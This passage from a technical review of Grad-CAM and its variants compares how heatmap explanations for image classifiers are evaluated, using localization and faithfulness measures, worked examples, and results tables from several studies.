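They support the argument with tests on the modified ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, for which HiResCAM provably shows each cell's exact contribution. To be fair to both methods, they chose the best brightness threshold separately for each method, class and network. Grad-CAM still had the higher mean IoU, with 31.8% against HiResCAM's 29.1% on the ResNet and 29.4% against 28.9% on the DenseNet. HiResCAM scored higher for 9 of the 20 classes on the DenseNet.

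Human judges also favoured Grad-CAM. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of ResNet heatmaps, one from Grad-CAM and one from HiResCAM, without naming the methods. Five workers judged each pair. For every class except "bus" and "potted plant", 18 of the 20, workers more often judged Grad-CAM's map to be more focused on the object. For sofas, 80% of the answers favoured Grad-CAM and 13% favoured HiResCAM. Workers also more often judged Grad-CAM's map to be larger for 16 classes.

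By this argument, a high IoU is not evidence of faithfulness. Draelos and Carin go further and hold that only a proof can establish faithfulness. That standard would leave no way to assess heatmaps for VGG-16 and many other networks, whereas measures that change the image can at least test a heatmap against the network's behaviour. Draelos and Carin still find IoU useful for methods that have such a proof, because a low value then indicates that the classifier relies on the background.

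Brain scans may provide a real example. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues trained a classifier on three kinds of tumour. Two of them cover similar areas of the last feature maps, about 2.5 cells for gliomas and 3.0 for meningiomas. Yet the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the tumour for 46.9% of meningiomas and only 9.4% of gliomas. Gliomas have indistinct edges and cause swelling in the surrounding tissue, so Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the classifier may recognize them partly by changes outside the annotated outline, but they did not test this.

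### Measures that change the image

The oldest of these measures compares the heatmap with an occlusion map. On 2,510 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, Selvaraju and colleagues found the following average rank correlations:

| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.168 |

The Grad-CAM paper concludes that Grad-CAM is more faithful than earlier methods. Its heatmaps do correlate better with occlusion maps than theirs, but the correlation of 0.25 is weak, and less than half the 0.60 reported for a network that answers questions about images. Some of the shortfall may come from the occlusion maps, which depend on the size and colour of the square used to cover parts of the image. Guided Grad-CAM scores slightly higher than Grad-CAM on this test, although its pictures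 barely change when the network's weights are randomized.

Deletion and insertion tests, which Petsiuk and colleagues popularized in 2018, rank all pixels by their brightness in the heatmap. The deletion test removes the brightest pixels first and plots the class probability against the share of pixels removed. The insertion test starts from a baseline image, often a blurred copy, and restores the brightest pixels first. Each test's score is the area under its curve. A good heatmap has a low deletion score, because the probability drops early, and a high insertion score, because it rises early.

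Insertion and deletion scores can disagree even without any technical flaw. Suppose a network recognizes a cat from either ear alone. A heatmap that marks only the left ear scores very well on insertion, because revealing that ear is enough for the network to recognize the cat, but poorly on deletion, because the right ear keeps the probability high after the left is removed.

Average drop, which comes from the paper that introduced the variant Grad-CAM++, works with the heatmap's values and not just their order. It multiplies the image by the normalized heatmap, so that dark regions of the map turn black, and measures how much confidence the network loses:

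$$\mathrm{AD} = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\max(0,\; P_n - P'_n)}{P_n}$$

Here $P_n$ is the class probability for image $n$, $P'_n$ is the probability after masking, and $N$ is the number of images. A lower value is better because the masking leaves the highlighted region visible.

ROAD (Remove and Debias) tries to make the removal less conspicuous. A grey hole in the shape of a bird may itself suggest a bird to the network. ROAD therefore fills each gap with values estimated from the surrounding pixels, plus some noise. In the version that Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, describe, the score compares two removals of the same size:

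$$\mathrm{ROAD} = \frac{1}{|K|} \sum_{k \in K} \left( P^{\mathrm{dark}}_k - P^{\mathrm{bright}}_k \right)$$

$P^{\mathrm{bright}}_k$ is the class probability after removing the brightest share $k$ of the pixels, and $P^{\mathrm{dark}}_k$ is the probability after removing the darkest share $k$. Domeniconi and colleagues use shares of 20, 40, 60 and 80%. A higher score is better.

### A classifier that recognizes boats by water

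A small example shows how these measures work for a classifier that ignores the object. An image has ten equal patches, of which two show a boat, four show water and four show sky. Each visible water patch adds 0.25 to the probability of "boat", so the probability is 1 for the whole image. The boat has no effect. A removed patch counts as absent, and patches that are equally bright in the heatmap are removed in random order.

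| Measure | Map marks the water | Map marks the boat | Map is uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU with the boat (higher is better) | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Pointing game | miss | hit | hit in 20% of cases |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Average drop (lower is better) | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| ROAD (higher is better) | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |

The map that highlights the boat gets a perfect score on IoU and the pointing game, although the boat had no influence on the output. On deletion, insertion and ROAD, the water map scores better than the boat map, which scores worse than a random order. The boat map also scores poorly on average drop, but the water map scores the same as a uniform one. Average drop has no penalty for leaving more of the image visible, so it favours large highlights.

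The example favors the measures that change the image, because it assumes that a removed patch has no effect of its own. In a real network, whatever replaces the patch is also input and can affect the output.

### What beating a random order establishes

Two studies from 2026 show how heatmaps are currently scored. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, trained a small CNN to recognize 38 hand signs. Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, used a similar network to recognize healthy and diseased radish, potato and pointed gourd plants. Both studies scored heatmaps for 200 test images and compared Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++ and a random order of pixels, but the plant study used only 50 images for the random order.

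| Study and pixel order | Deletion | Insertion | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs, Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 | 53.7% |
| Signs, Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 | 97.4% |
| Signs, random | 0.211 | 0.605 | not reported |
| Plants, Grad-CAM | 0.356 | 0.932 | 41.5% |
| Plants, Grad-CAM++ | 0.340 | 0.925 | 61.6% |
| Plants, random | 0.225 | 0.902 | not reported |

For hand signs, Grad-CAM clearly beats the random order on both curves. Ahmed and Syfullah take this as confirmation that the highlighted region is the evidence the network relies on. The result establishes that the heatmap contains information about which pixels affect the output, but a random order is easy to beat. A fixed bright spot in the centre would probably beat it too if most photographs show the hand there. An outline of the hand from a program with no access to the classifier might also beat it. The result also doesn't mean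 that every highlighted place mattered, since an order can be much better than random and still rank places highly that the network did not use.

For plants, both heatmaps beat the random order on insertion but do worse than it on deletion. Mandal and colleagues explain that the leaf fills most of the frame and the evidence is spread across it, so the network can lose a compact region and still recognize the disease. They consider insertion and average drop more informative for such images. They may be right, but they set aside the measure on which the heatmaps did poorly, and the remaining evidence is modest. On insertion, the random order scores 0.902, and Grad-CAM scores only 0.030 higher.

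In both studies, Grad-CAM's largest advantage over Grad-CAM++ is in average drop. Both papers describe the Grad-CAM maps as broader, and a broader map leaves more of the image visible, so part of this advantage may come from map size alone. Deletion and insertion depend only on how a map ranks the pixels. They also favour Grad-CAM in the hand-sign study, but in the plant study each favours a different method, and the differences are small.

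### Altered images and the training distribution

A network trained on ordinary photographs may give erratic output for images with holes, black surroundings or scattered missing pixels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the score may fall after a removal because of the lost feature or because of the noise that the removal introduces, and that the two causes are hard to separate.

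The random scores in the table suggest how large this effect can be. When pixels are removed in random order, the deletion test scores images that keep 90%, 80%, 70% of their original pixels, and so on. The insertion test scores the same mixtures in reverse order. If both tests used the same replacement, their random scores would be equal on average. Instead, deletion scores 0.211 and insertion 0.605 for the signs, and 0.225 and 0.902 for the plants. Both papers mention a blurred baseline, but the deletion test probably filled the gaps with something else, such as a flat colour. If so, changing the replacement affected the scores more than any change of heatmap did.

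The heatmaps may have lost to a random order on deletion because the plant network is sensitive to noise. In other tests, the network kept more than 90% accuracy under all but the strongest of five levels of blur. With added noise, its accuracy fell from 97% at the second level to 67% at the third and 20% at the fifth. Scattered missing pixels resemble noise, so removing pixels at random may harm this network more than removing a compact patch, whatever the patch contains. A fairer control would remove regions of the same shape from other places, for instance by using the heatmap of a different image.

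Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suspect the opposite effect in their brain scans. Their own method, which combines several layers, had the best insertion score, at 0.847 against 0.823 for Grad-CAM, but its deletion score was 0.510, worse than Grad-CAM's 0.465. They suggest that deletion with a finely structured map removes scattered pixels, which damages the scan less than one large hole would. They also consider deletion least reliable on medical images, because replacing tissue makes the scan very different from anything in the training data. Both explanations can be right, since the networks and images differ. In either case, the shape of the removed area affects the score independently of its content.

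*Back to the Baseline*, a 2025 paper on deletion and insertion, argues that the ranking of methods depends heavily on what replaces the removed pixels. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, adds that the result depends on the size of the pieces removed and on whether the test follows the probability of the predicted class or the correct one. A deletion score reported without these details is hard to compare with a score from another paper.

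One remedy is to retrain the network on images with the highlighted pixels removed, so that the gaps are no longer unfamiliar. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* reports that when Hooker and colleagues did this, several attribution methods performed about as well as a random ranking. But the retrained network is a different model and may learn to use evidence that the original did not use. ROAD keeps the original network and makes the gaps less noticeable, although its filled-in images are still artificial.

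### How far the measures agree

The disagreement extends beyond a few unusual networks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites Tomsett and colleagues' finding that popular faithfulness measures correlate only weakly, and that the method that ranks highest on one measure often ranks lowest on another. *DocXEval* (2026) found a similar pattern for models that process documents. One faithfulness measure had correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 with others, while two did not correlate with the rest.

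Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found a clear reversal for Grad-CAM and related methods on PASCAL VOC. They measured localization on 1,401 photographs and faithfulness on 180.

| Method | IoU | Pointing game | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 42.8% | 88.2% | 0.372 | 0.821 |
| Grad-CAM | 37.8% | 89.0% | 0.361 | 0.837 |
| HiResCAM | 34.8% | 91.4% | 0.341 | 0.854 |

IoU ranks the three methods in the reverse order of the other measures. The objects cover 44% of the image on average, so a broad highlight overlaps them better than a compact one. On the brain scans, the tumours cover about 3% of the image, and this difference in target size was enough to change which method scored higher, with HiResCAM reaching an IoU of 14.4% and Grad-CAM 11.8%.

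A heatmap that hardly depends on the classifier can also get a good pointing-game score. On the same scans, LayerCAM, another variant, placed its brightest point inside the tumour in 30.7% of cases, compared with 19.9% for Grad-CAM. But after Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues randomized only the final classification layer, LayerCAM's maps still had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the originals, compared with 0.33 for Grad-CAM's.

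Domeniconi and colleagues tested the measures, starting with maps that contain no information. One map was 0.5 everywhere except at two pixels. Multiplying a photograph by this map only halves its brightness, and the networks' confidence fell so little that the average drop was comparable to that of genuine methods. The map scored low on ROAD, however. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues left average drop out of their evaluation because of a flaw others had found in it.

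Domeniconi and colleagues then built a dataset in which the region a heatmap should highlight is largely known. Each image shows a small coloured circle, square or triangle, filled or empty, on a crowded scene from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All classes share the same pool of backgrounds, so only the shape can reveal the class, and the networks reached about 99% accuracy. The researchers computed maps with ten attribution methods and checked how well each measure's scores correlated with the maps' similarity to the true shape. Average drop had the lowest correlation on both this dataset and a separate set of synthetic birds, while ROAD did better. The researchers' own measure, ARCC, which combines ROAD with penalties for large or unstable maps, did best on the shapes and about as well as ROAD on the birds.

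This is good evidence against average drop but weaker evidence for ARCC, because ARCC penalizes large maps and the shapes in this dataset are small. The ten methods included Grad-CAM++ and Guided Grad-CAM but not plain Grad-CAM. The reference answer also covers the whole shape, but a network might recognize a triangle from one corner. A faithful map of that corner would lose points for leaving out the rest, so Draelos and Carin's objection to IoU still partly applies even to this dataset.

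## Variants that change the weights

Most successors of Grad-CAM keep its weighted sum of feature maps and change how they compute the weights. Some use the gradients differently, some measure what happens when part of the network or image is missing, and one doesn't use the class at all. In an August 2026 review, Eshghi and colleagues argue that such methods cannot be ranked on a single scale, because a method may gain speed, spatial detail or independence from gradients but lose something else. The methods also measure different things, so two heatmaps that differ may both be correct.

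The table shows how the variants differ on the four-cell network used earlier to test averaging. The network's class score is 4, and its cells contribute 8 and 2 in the top row and 0 and −6 in the bottom row. A slash separates the two rows. Score-CAM is missing because it needs an input image, and the example begins at the feature maps.

| Method | Source of the weights | Map before the final ReLU |
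|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | each cell's own gradient | 8, 2 / 0, −6 |
| Grad-CAM | average gradient | 2, 0 / 2, 0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | weighted sum of positive gradients | 0.44, 0.2 / 0.44, 0.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | average gradient, weighted by activation | 4, −1 / 4, −3 |
| Ablation-CAM | drop in the score when the map is removed | 4, −1 / 4, −3 |
| Eigen-CAM | main pattern in the activations | 0, 1 / 0, 3 |
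| LayerCAM | each cell's own gradient, if positive | 8, 2 / 0, 0 |

Every method in the table that gives each feature map a single weight gets at least one cell wrong. All of them except Eigen-CAM highlight the bottom left cell, which has no effect on the score, and Eigen-CAM leaves the most important cell dark.

### Grad-CAM++ and positive gradients

Grad-CAM++ was a response to pictures with several objects of the same class. Suppose a photograph shows a large dog and a small one, and a different filter responds to each. If the gradients for the small dog's filter are high at only a few cells, their average over the whole grid is low, and the small dog may fade from the heatmap. Grad-CAM++ therefore gives each cell its own coefficient $\beta^k_{ij}$ and discards negative gradients. With $g^k_{ij}$ for the gradient $\partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$, the channel weight is

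$$w^c_k = \sum_{i,j} \beta^k_{ij} \, \mathrm{ReLU}\left(g^k_{ij}\right), \qquad \beta^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{2 + g^k_{ij} \sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}}$$

The general formula for the coefficients contains second and third derivatives. If the output is the exponential of the class score, these become powers of the ordinary gradient, and the formula simplifies to the one above. The coefficient is set to zero where the gradient is zero.

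Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found several errors in the derivation. It solves one equation per class for a separate unknown at every cell of every map, although such an equation has infinitely many solutions. It also treats the coefficients as constants while differentiating, even though they depend on the feature maps. Lerma and Lucas compare this to solving $\alpha x = x^2$ by differentiating both sides and concluding that $\alpha = 2x$, when the answer is $\alpha = x$. The derivation also provides no reason to choose $\exp(y^c)$ over, say, $\exp(2y^c)$, which would give different coefficients.

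A formula with a faulty derivation may still work, so they also examined the coefficients. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the term added to 2 in the denominator was usually small, so most coefficients were close to 1/2. For one image, they lay between about 0.48 and 0.53, apart from outliers, and the results were similar for 10,000 images from ImageNetV2, a newer test set for ImageNet classifiers. If all coefficients are equal, they have no effect after normalization, and Grad-CAM++ reduces to Grad-CAM with the negative gradients set to zero. It then no longer compensates for the small dog's few cells, which was the purpose of the coefficients. The outliers ranged from about −1.4 million to 560,000 because the denominator sometimes comes close to zero, and they have no sensible interpretation.

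To compare the methods, Lerma and Lucas multiplied each image by each method's heatmap and ran VGG-16 on the results. They then divided the class probability for one method by that for another. The table gives the geometric mean of this ratio over 4,219 images for which the network had given the correct class a probability above 0.5.

| Comparison | Gradients of the class score | Gradients of the probability |
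|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ to Grad-CAM | 1.24 | 1.27 |
| Positive gradients only to Grad-CAM | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM++ to positive gradients only | 1.06 | 1.01 |

The equivalence holds well for gradients of the probability, while for gradients of the class score it holds on average but less well for individual images. The standard deviation of the logarithm of the last ratio was 0.41 for the class score, a factor of about 1.5, and 0.11 for the probability. The experiment covers only one network. Still, most of the advantage over Grad-CAM clearly comes from dropping the negative gradients. It is doubtful that this advantage reflects greater faithfulness, because average drop masks an image with its heatmap, which favours broad maps.

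Dropping negative gradients has a cost. In the four-cell example, the second filter raises the score at the top right and lowers it at the bottom right. Grad-CAM++ counts only the positive gradient, then applies the resulting weight to the whole map. The bottom right cell, which lowered the score by 6, becomes the brightest in the heatmap. (The gradients in this example are so large that the coefficients are 1/18 and 1/10. With equal coefficients, the map would be 2, 0.5 / 2, 1.5, which still highlights that cell.)

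In networks that end in global average pooling and one linear layer, all gradients within a feature map are equal, so Grad-CAM++ removes every filter that counts against the class. A heatmap cell can then stay bright even if the evidence against the class outweighs the evidence for it. Unlike Grad-CAM's heatmap, the result does not split the class score exactly among the cells.

### XGrad-CAM and Ablation-CAM

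*Axiom-based Grad-CAM* (2020) begins with two conditions that channel weights should meet and derives a method, XGrad-CAM, from them. Let $y^c_{\setminus k}$ be the class score after feature map $k$ has been set to zero. The sensitivity axiom requires each map's total in the heatmap to equal the drop in the score when that map is removed. The conservation axiom requires all the totals together to equal the score:

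$$\sum_{i,j} w^c_k A^k_{ij} = y^c - y^c_{\setminus k}, \qquad \sum_k \sum_{i,j} w^c_k A^k_{ij} = y^c$$

In general, no set of weights satisfies both, so XGrad-CAM uses an approximation. It averages the gradients within a map, but gives each gradient a share proportional to the activation at its cell:

$$w^c_k = \sum_{i,j} \frac{A^k_{ij}}{\sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}} \, g^k_{ij}$$

Gradients at cells where the filter did not respond do not affect the weight. Both axioms hold exactly if the later layers are linear and have no bias. In a deeper network, removing a map may switch some ReLUs on or off, and the gradients do not reflect this.

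Ablation-CAM measures the drop directly. Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, proposed it in response to criticism of gradient-based methods. It sets one feature map to zero, runs the rest of the network again and computes

$$w^c_k = \frac{y^c - y^c_{\setminus k}}{\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}}$$

Another version divides the drop by the original class score instead of the map's sum.

In the four-cell example, removing the first map lowers the score from 4 to −4, and removing the second raises it to 8. Each map sums to 4, so the weights are 2 and −1, and XGrad-CAM gives the same weights. The resulting map meets both axioms exactly, since the weighted maps total 8 and −4, which match the changes in score and add up to the class score. Yet the two left-hand cells are equally bright, although only the upper one matters, and the top right cell counts as evidence against the class when it is evidence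 for it. This can happen because the axioms constrain only the total for each filter, not where that total is placed in the map.

In one respect the result is better than Grad-CAM's, because the bottom right cell, which counts most against the class, gets the lowest value.

*Axiom-based Grad-CAM* proves that XGrad-CAM, Ablation-CAM and Grad-CAM coincide on networks that end in global average pooling and one linear layer. In such a network, the gradients are equal across each map, so XGrad-CAM's weighted average is the same as Grad-CAM's plain average. Ablation-CAM removes each map in turn, which lowers the score by exactly the map's channel weight times its sum. The version of Ablation-CAM that divides by the class score still differs, because its weights also grow with each map's average activation.

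Measuring the drop in score solves one problem with gradients. In the earlier example of a score that has levelled off, the gradient is zero, but Ablation-CAM gives the feature a positive weight because removing it lowers the score. Ablation fails, however, when features can replace each other. If either of two filters is enough to produce the full score, removing one changes nothing, so both get a weight of zero.

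XGrad-CAM can work poorly on networks whose feature maps can be negative, because it divides by the sum of the feature map, which may then be close to zero. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found that, on an EfficientNet trained on brain scans, the brightest point of the XGrad-CAM heatmap fell inside the tumour in 7.2% of cases, compared with 19.9% for Grad-CAM. They used feature maps from before the last activation function, which violates XGrad-CAM's assumptions, and do not treat the result as evidence against the method on ReLU networks.

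### Score-CAM

Score-CAM uses each feature map as a mask for the image. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, enlarge the map to the size of the image, rescale it to the range from 0 to 1 and multiply the image by it. The weight is the difference between the network's output for the masked image and its output for a baseline image $I_0$:

$$w^c_k = f^c\left(I \odot \hat{A}^k\right) - f^c\left(I_0\right)$$

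Here $f^c$ is the output for class $c$ and $\hat{A}^k$ is the enlarged and rescaled map. Ablation-CAM measures how much the class output drops when a feature map is removed, whereas Score-CAM measures the output when only the region where the filter responded is kept. If either of two regions is enough to recognize a cat, Score-CAM gives high weights to the maps for both.

Wang and colleagues avoid gradients because they can be noisy or vanish, and because of "false confidence", which they illustrate with three feature maps from one photograph. Grad-CAM gave the maps weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021, but the map with the highest weight, which covered the animal's head, raised the class score least when used as a mask. This is weaker evidence against Grad-CAM than it seems, because rescaling the mask removes the strength of the filter's response. In Grad-CAM, a map's contribution depends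 on that strength as well as its weight, so a map with a high weight can contribute little if the filter responded weakly.

In Score-CAM, a filter that responds across most of the image produces a mask that leaves most of the image visible, so its map can get a high weight whatever the filter detects. Masked images also differ from ordinary photographs, as do the images used in deletion and insertion tests. Score-CAM still gives each map one weight, so it can highlight places that the classifier cannot use, as it did in the test with an unseen strip.

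The heatmap also depends on whether the method uses class scores or probabilities. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, the "cat" heatmap marked both animals when computed from class scores, but only the cat when computed from probabilities. The published algorithm also passes the weights through a softmax across channels, which makes them all positive and add up to one, so no filter can count against the class. If the outputs are probabilities, the largest weight can then be at most $e \approx 2.7$ times the smallest, which brings the heatmap close to a plain sum of the feature maps.

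Wang and colleagues compared the methods on VGG-16. The first four rows of the table come from 2,000 ImageNet images. For average drop and average increase, the researchers kept only half the pixels of each image, which limits the advantage of broad maps. Average increase is the share of images for which masking raised the network's confidence. The last row comes from 500 images whose objects cover at most half the picture.

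| Measure | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop (lower is better) | 47.8% | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| Average increase (higher is better) | 19.6% | 18.9% | 30.6% |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.089 | 0.082 | 0.077 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.357 | 0.346 | 0.386 |
| Share of brightness inside the object's box | 48.1% | 49.3% | 63.7% |

Score-CAM's large gains in average drop and average increase are partly due to its design, because both measures resemble the procedure that sets its weights. Deletion and insertion are more independent of that procedure, and Score-CAM does slightly better on both, which is some evidence that its heatmaps are more faithful. The last row measures localization.

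### Eigen-CAM

Eigen-CAM uses neither gradients nor a class. It arranges the activations in a matrix with one row per cell and one column per feature map, and finds the combination of maps that accounts for the largest share of the squared activations. If $v$ is the list of coefficients in this combination, called the first principal component, the heatmap is

$$L_{ij} = \sum_k v_k A^k_{ij}$$

In the four-cell example, the squared values add up to 8 in the first map and 10 in the second, and the maps do not overlap. The first principal component therefore consists of the second map alone. The heatmap is brightest at the bottom right, where the evidence against the class is strongest, and it would be the same for any other class. (Some versions subtract each map's average first, which can change the result.)

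Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues randomized the final classification layer of their brain-scan network and found that Eigen-CAM's maps still had a correlation of 1.000 with the originals. The maps could not change, because Eigen-CAM computes them only from activations that come before that layer. They can show which part of an image dominates the network's features, but not why the network chose one class over another.

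### LayerCAM

LayerCAM gives every cell its own weight, as HiResCAM does, but sets negative gradients to zero before multiplying:

$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\left(g^k_{ij}\right) A^k_{ij} \right)$$

According to Eshghi and colleagues, LayerCAM is meant to obtain fine detail from shallower layers. A cell that cannot affect the score has zero gradients and stays dark, so LayerCAM avoids the false highlight in the four-cell example. In that example, its heatmap after the final ReLU is identical to HiResCAM's.

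HiResCAM and LayerCAM differ when filters have opposite effects on the score at the same cell. If one filter adds 5 to the score and another subtracts 5, HiResCAM gives the cell a value of 0 and LayerCAM gives it 5. LayerCAM also cannot map the evidence against a class, because it discards negative terms before summing the channels. At the last layer of a pooled network, where the gradients within a map are equal, LayerCAM reduces to Grad-CAM restricted to positive gradients.

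This may also explain why LayerCAM's maps barely changed when Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues randomized the final layer. With random weights, some filters drop out and the rest all contribute positively, so the heatmap stays bright wherever many filters respond, whichever class the user selects.

### Finer-CAM and ShapleyCAM

Finer-CAM leaves Grad-CAM's averaging as it is and subtracts the score of a similar reference class from the target. With $d$ for the reference class and $\gamma$ for the weight the user gives it, the channel weights and the signed map are

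$$w_k = \alpha^c_k - \gamma \, \alpha^d_k, \qquad S_{ij} = S^c_{ij} - \gamma \, S^d_{ij}$$

For example, suppose one filter responds to a bird's body and another to a bar on its wing. Their channel weights are 3 and 2 for one species and 3 and 0 for a similar one. Grad-CAM gives the body more weight than the wing bar. With $\gamma = 1$, the body's weight falls to 0 and the wing bar's stays at 2. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the weights are 1.5 and 2, so the body remains visible.

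The new heatmap is no more faithful than the old one, since both are correct but the new one explains the difference between two class scores instead of a single score. A user who took the map with $\gamma = 1$ to show what raised the score would wrongly conclude that the body did not matter. A fair deletion test for Finer-CAM should therefore record the difference between the two scores, not just the score of the chosen class. The same caution applies to CASE, which removes what a class shares with its rivals. On networks without pooling, Finer-CAM also has the false highlights that averaging causes.

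ShapleyCAM, which Cai proposed in 2025, tries to capture the effect of removing a feature and not just of changing it slightly. It approximates the score with a second-order Taylor expansion, which includes the rate at which the gradients change, and computes Shapley values (a way of sharing out a total, from game theory) for this approximation. The resulting channel weight is

$$w^c_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \left( g^k_{ij} - \tfrac{1}{2} \left( \mathcal{H} A \right)^k_{ij} \right)$$

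where $\mathcal{H}$ contains the second derivatives of the score with respect to all feature-map values. For a network with a single feature $a$ and the score $4a - a^2$, the gradient at $a = 2$ is zero, so Grad-CAM gives the feature no credit. The second derivative is −2, so the corrected weight is $0 - \frac{1}{2} \times (-2) \times 2 = 2$. Multiplying it by the activation gives 4, which is exactly the score.

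The correction has no effect on many common classifiers if the target is the class score. Networks built from convolutions, ReLUs, max pooling and linear layers are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. ShapleyCAM then gives the same weights as Grad-CAM, so it would not fix the example with the levelled-off ReLU. The correction can change the weights if the network has smooth activation functions or the target includes a probability, such as Cai's $y^c + \ln P_c$.

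### SVD-Fusion CAM

SVD-Fusion CAM, the method of Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, lies between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM. It applies singular value decomposition (SVD) to the matrix of gradients $G$ (cells by channels), which writes the matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

$$G = \sum_{r} \sigma_r \, u_r v_r^{\top}$$

Each $u_r$ is a pattern over the cells, $v_r$ gives that pattern's strength in each channel, and $\sigma_r$ gives its overall size. The method keeps the one to three largest patterns and multiplies the resulting weights by the feature maps cell by cell. If it kept all the patterns, it would be identical to HiResCAM.

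In the four-cell example, the largest pattern contains only the gradient of 4 at the top left. Keeping only this pattern gives the map 8, 0 / 0, 0, which omits the smaller positive contribution at the top right. The ignored cell stays dark, as does any cell whose gradients are all zero, because such a cell is zero in every pattern.

Using only the channel strengths $v_1$ as weights is risky because an SVD does not determine the sign of a pattern. The software returned the opposite sign to the average gradient for all the brain scans and 90.7% of the photographs, so the final ReLU kept the wrong part of the map. Multiplying $u_1$ by $v_1$ avoids the problem because their signs always flip together.

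The full method also combines maps from two layers. On brain scans, adding a layer with a finer grid raised the share of maps whose brightest point was inside the tumour from 25.8% to 43.3%. The finer layer alone does not explain this gain, because the share fell from 20.5% to 18.7% when Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues combined the same layers in a method with one weight per channel.

They prove that their weights are the best approximation to the gradients for a given number of patterns, though HiResCAM has no approximation error. They acknowledge that keeping few patterns makes the map more concentrated but somewhat less faithful to the gradients.

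### Gains in localization and in faithfulness

The same experiments allow a direct comparison of most variants. Lift is the share of a heatmap's brightness that falls inside the annotated region, divided by that region's share of the image, so a uniform map has a lift of 1. The last column gives the rank correlation between each heatmap and the one computed after the final layer is randomized. A high value means the heatmap hardly depends on that layer.

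| Method | Lift, photographs | Lift, brain scans | Insertion, photographs | Insertion, brain scans | Correlation, brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD-Fusion CAM, two layers | 1.71 | 2.31 | 0.848 | 0.847 | 0.28 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, one layer | 1.72 | 2.19 | 0.838 | 0.845 | 0.31 |
| HiResCAM | 1.63 | 2.02 | 0.854 | 0.840 | 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.53 | 1.65 | 0.837 | 0.823 | 0.33 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1.40 | 1.76 | 0.821 | 0.766 | 0.68 |
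| LayerCAM | 1.37 | 1.67 | 0.813 | 0.806 | 0.92 |
| XGrad-CAM | 1.14 | 0.65 | 0.674 | 0.695 | 0.49 |
| Eigen-CAM | 1.02 | 0.56 | 0.640 | 0.706 | 1.00 |

SVD-Fusion CAM clearly improves localization over HiResCAM, while its faithfulness is about the same. The difference in insertion is not significant on photographs, and the two-layer version's small lead in insertion on brain scans is no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. HiResCAM does better on deletion on both datasets.

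Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM have slightly higher lift than Grad-CAM on the brain scans, but they have lower insertion scores on both sets and depend much less on the final layer. The higher lift is a gain in localization, while the lower insertion scores suggest a loss of faithfulness. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues computed LayerCAM only at the last convolutional layer, but its advantage is meant to appear at other layers. The methods that beat Grad-CAM on insertion in both sets all keep negative gradients and weight each cell separately.

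### What each method costs

In the table, $K$ is the number of feature maps in the chosen layer, which is 512 in VGG-16 and 2,048 in ResNet-50. The times are averages that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues measured on one graphics processor.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1 | 916 ms |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1 | 1 | 922 ms |
| LayerCAM | 1 | 1 | 916 ms |
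| XGrad-CAM, HiResCAM | 1 | 1 | about the same as Grad-CAM |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, two layers | 1 | 1 | 944 ms |
| Finer-CAM | 1 | 1 | not measured |
| ShapleyCAM | 1 | 2 | not measured |
| Eigen-CAM | 1 | 0 | 4,025 ms |
| Ablation-CAM | 1, plus $K$ through the later layers | 0 | not measured |
| Score-CAM | $K$ + 2 | 0 | 7,496 ms |

Finer-CAM needs only one backward pass because the difference between two scores is a single number. ShapleyCAM needs a second backward pass for the second derivatives. Score-CAM needs one forward pass for the feature maps, one for the baseline and one for each masked image. Ablation-CAM also repeats its computation for every feature map, but it can start from the stored maps, which takes little computation if only a few layers follow. Eigen-CAM was slow in this test because of how the software computed the principal component, and Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues note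 that a faster method exists.

Score-CAM took about 8 times as long as Grad-CAM here, but more than 60 times as long in Cai's measurements. The ratios differ mainly because Grad-CAM took 916 milliseconds per image here and about 36 in Cai's test. A large fixed overhead makes the extra passes seem to add little time, so the number of passes is a better guide to running time on other hardware.

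## Choosing the layer, and applying Grad-CAM to vision transformers

A Grad-CAM heatmap depends on which layer supplies the feature maps, as well as on the weights. Late layers respond to objects and their parts, but their feature maps have a coarse grid. Early layers have a finer grid but respond to edges and textures that occur all over the image.

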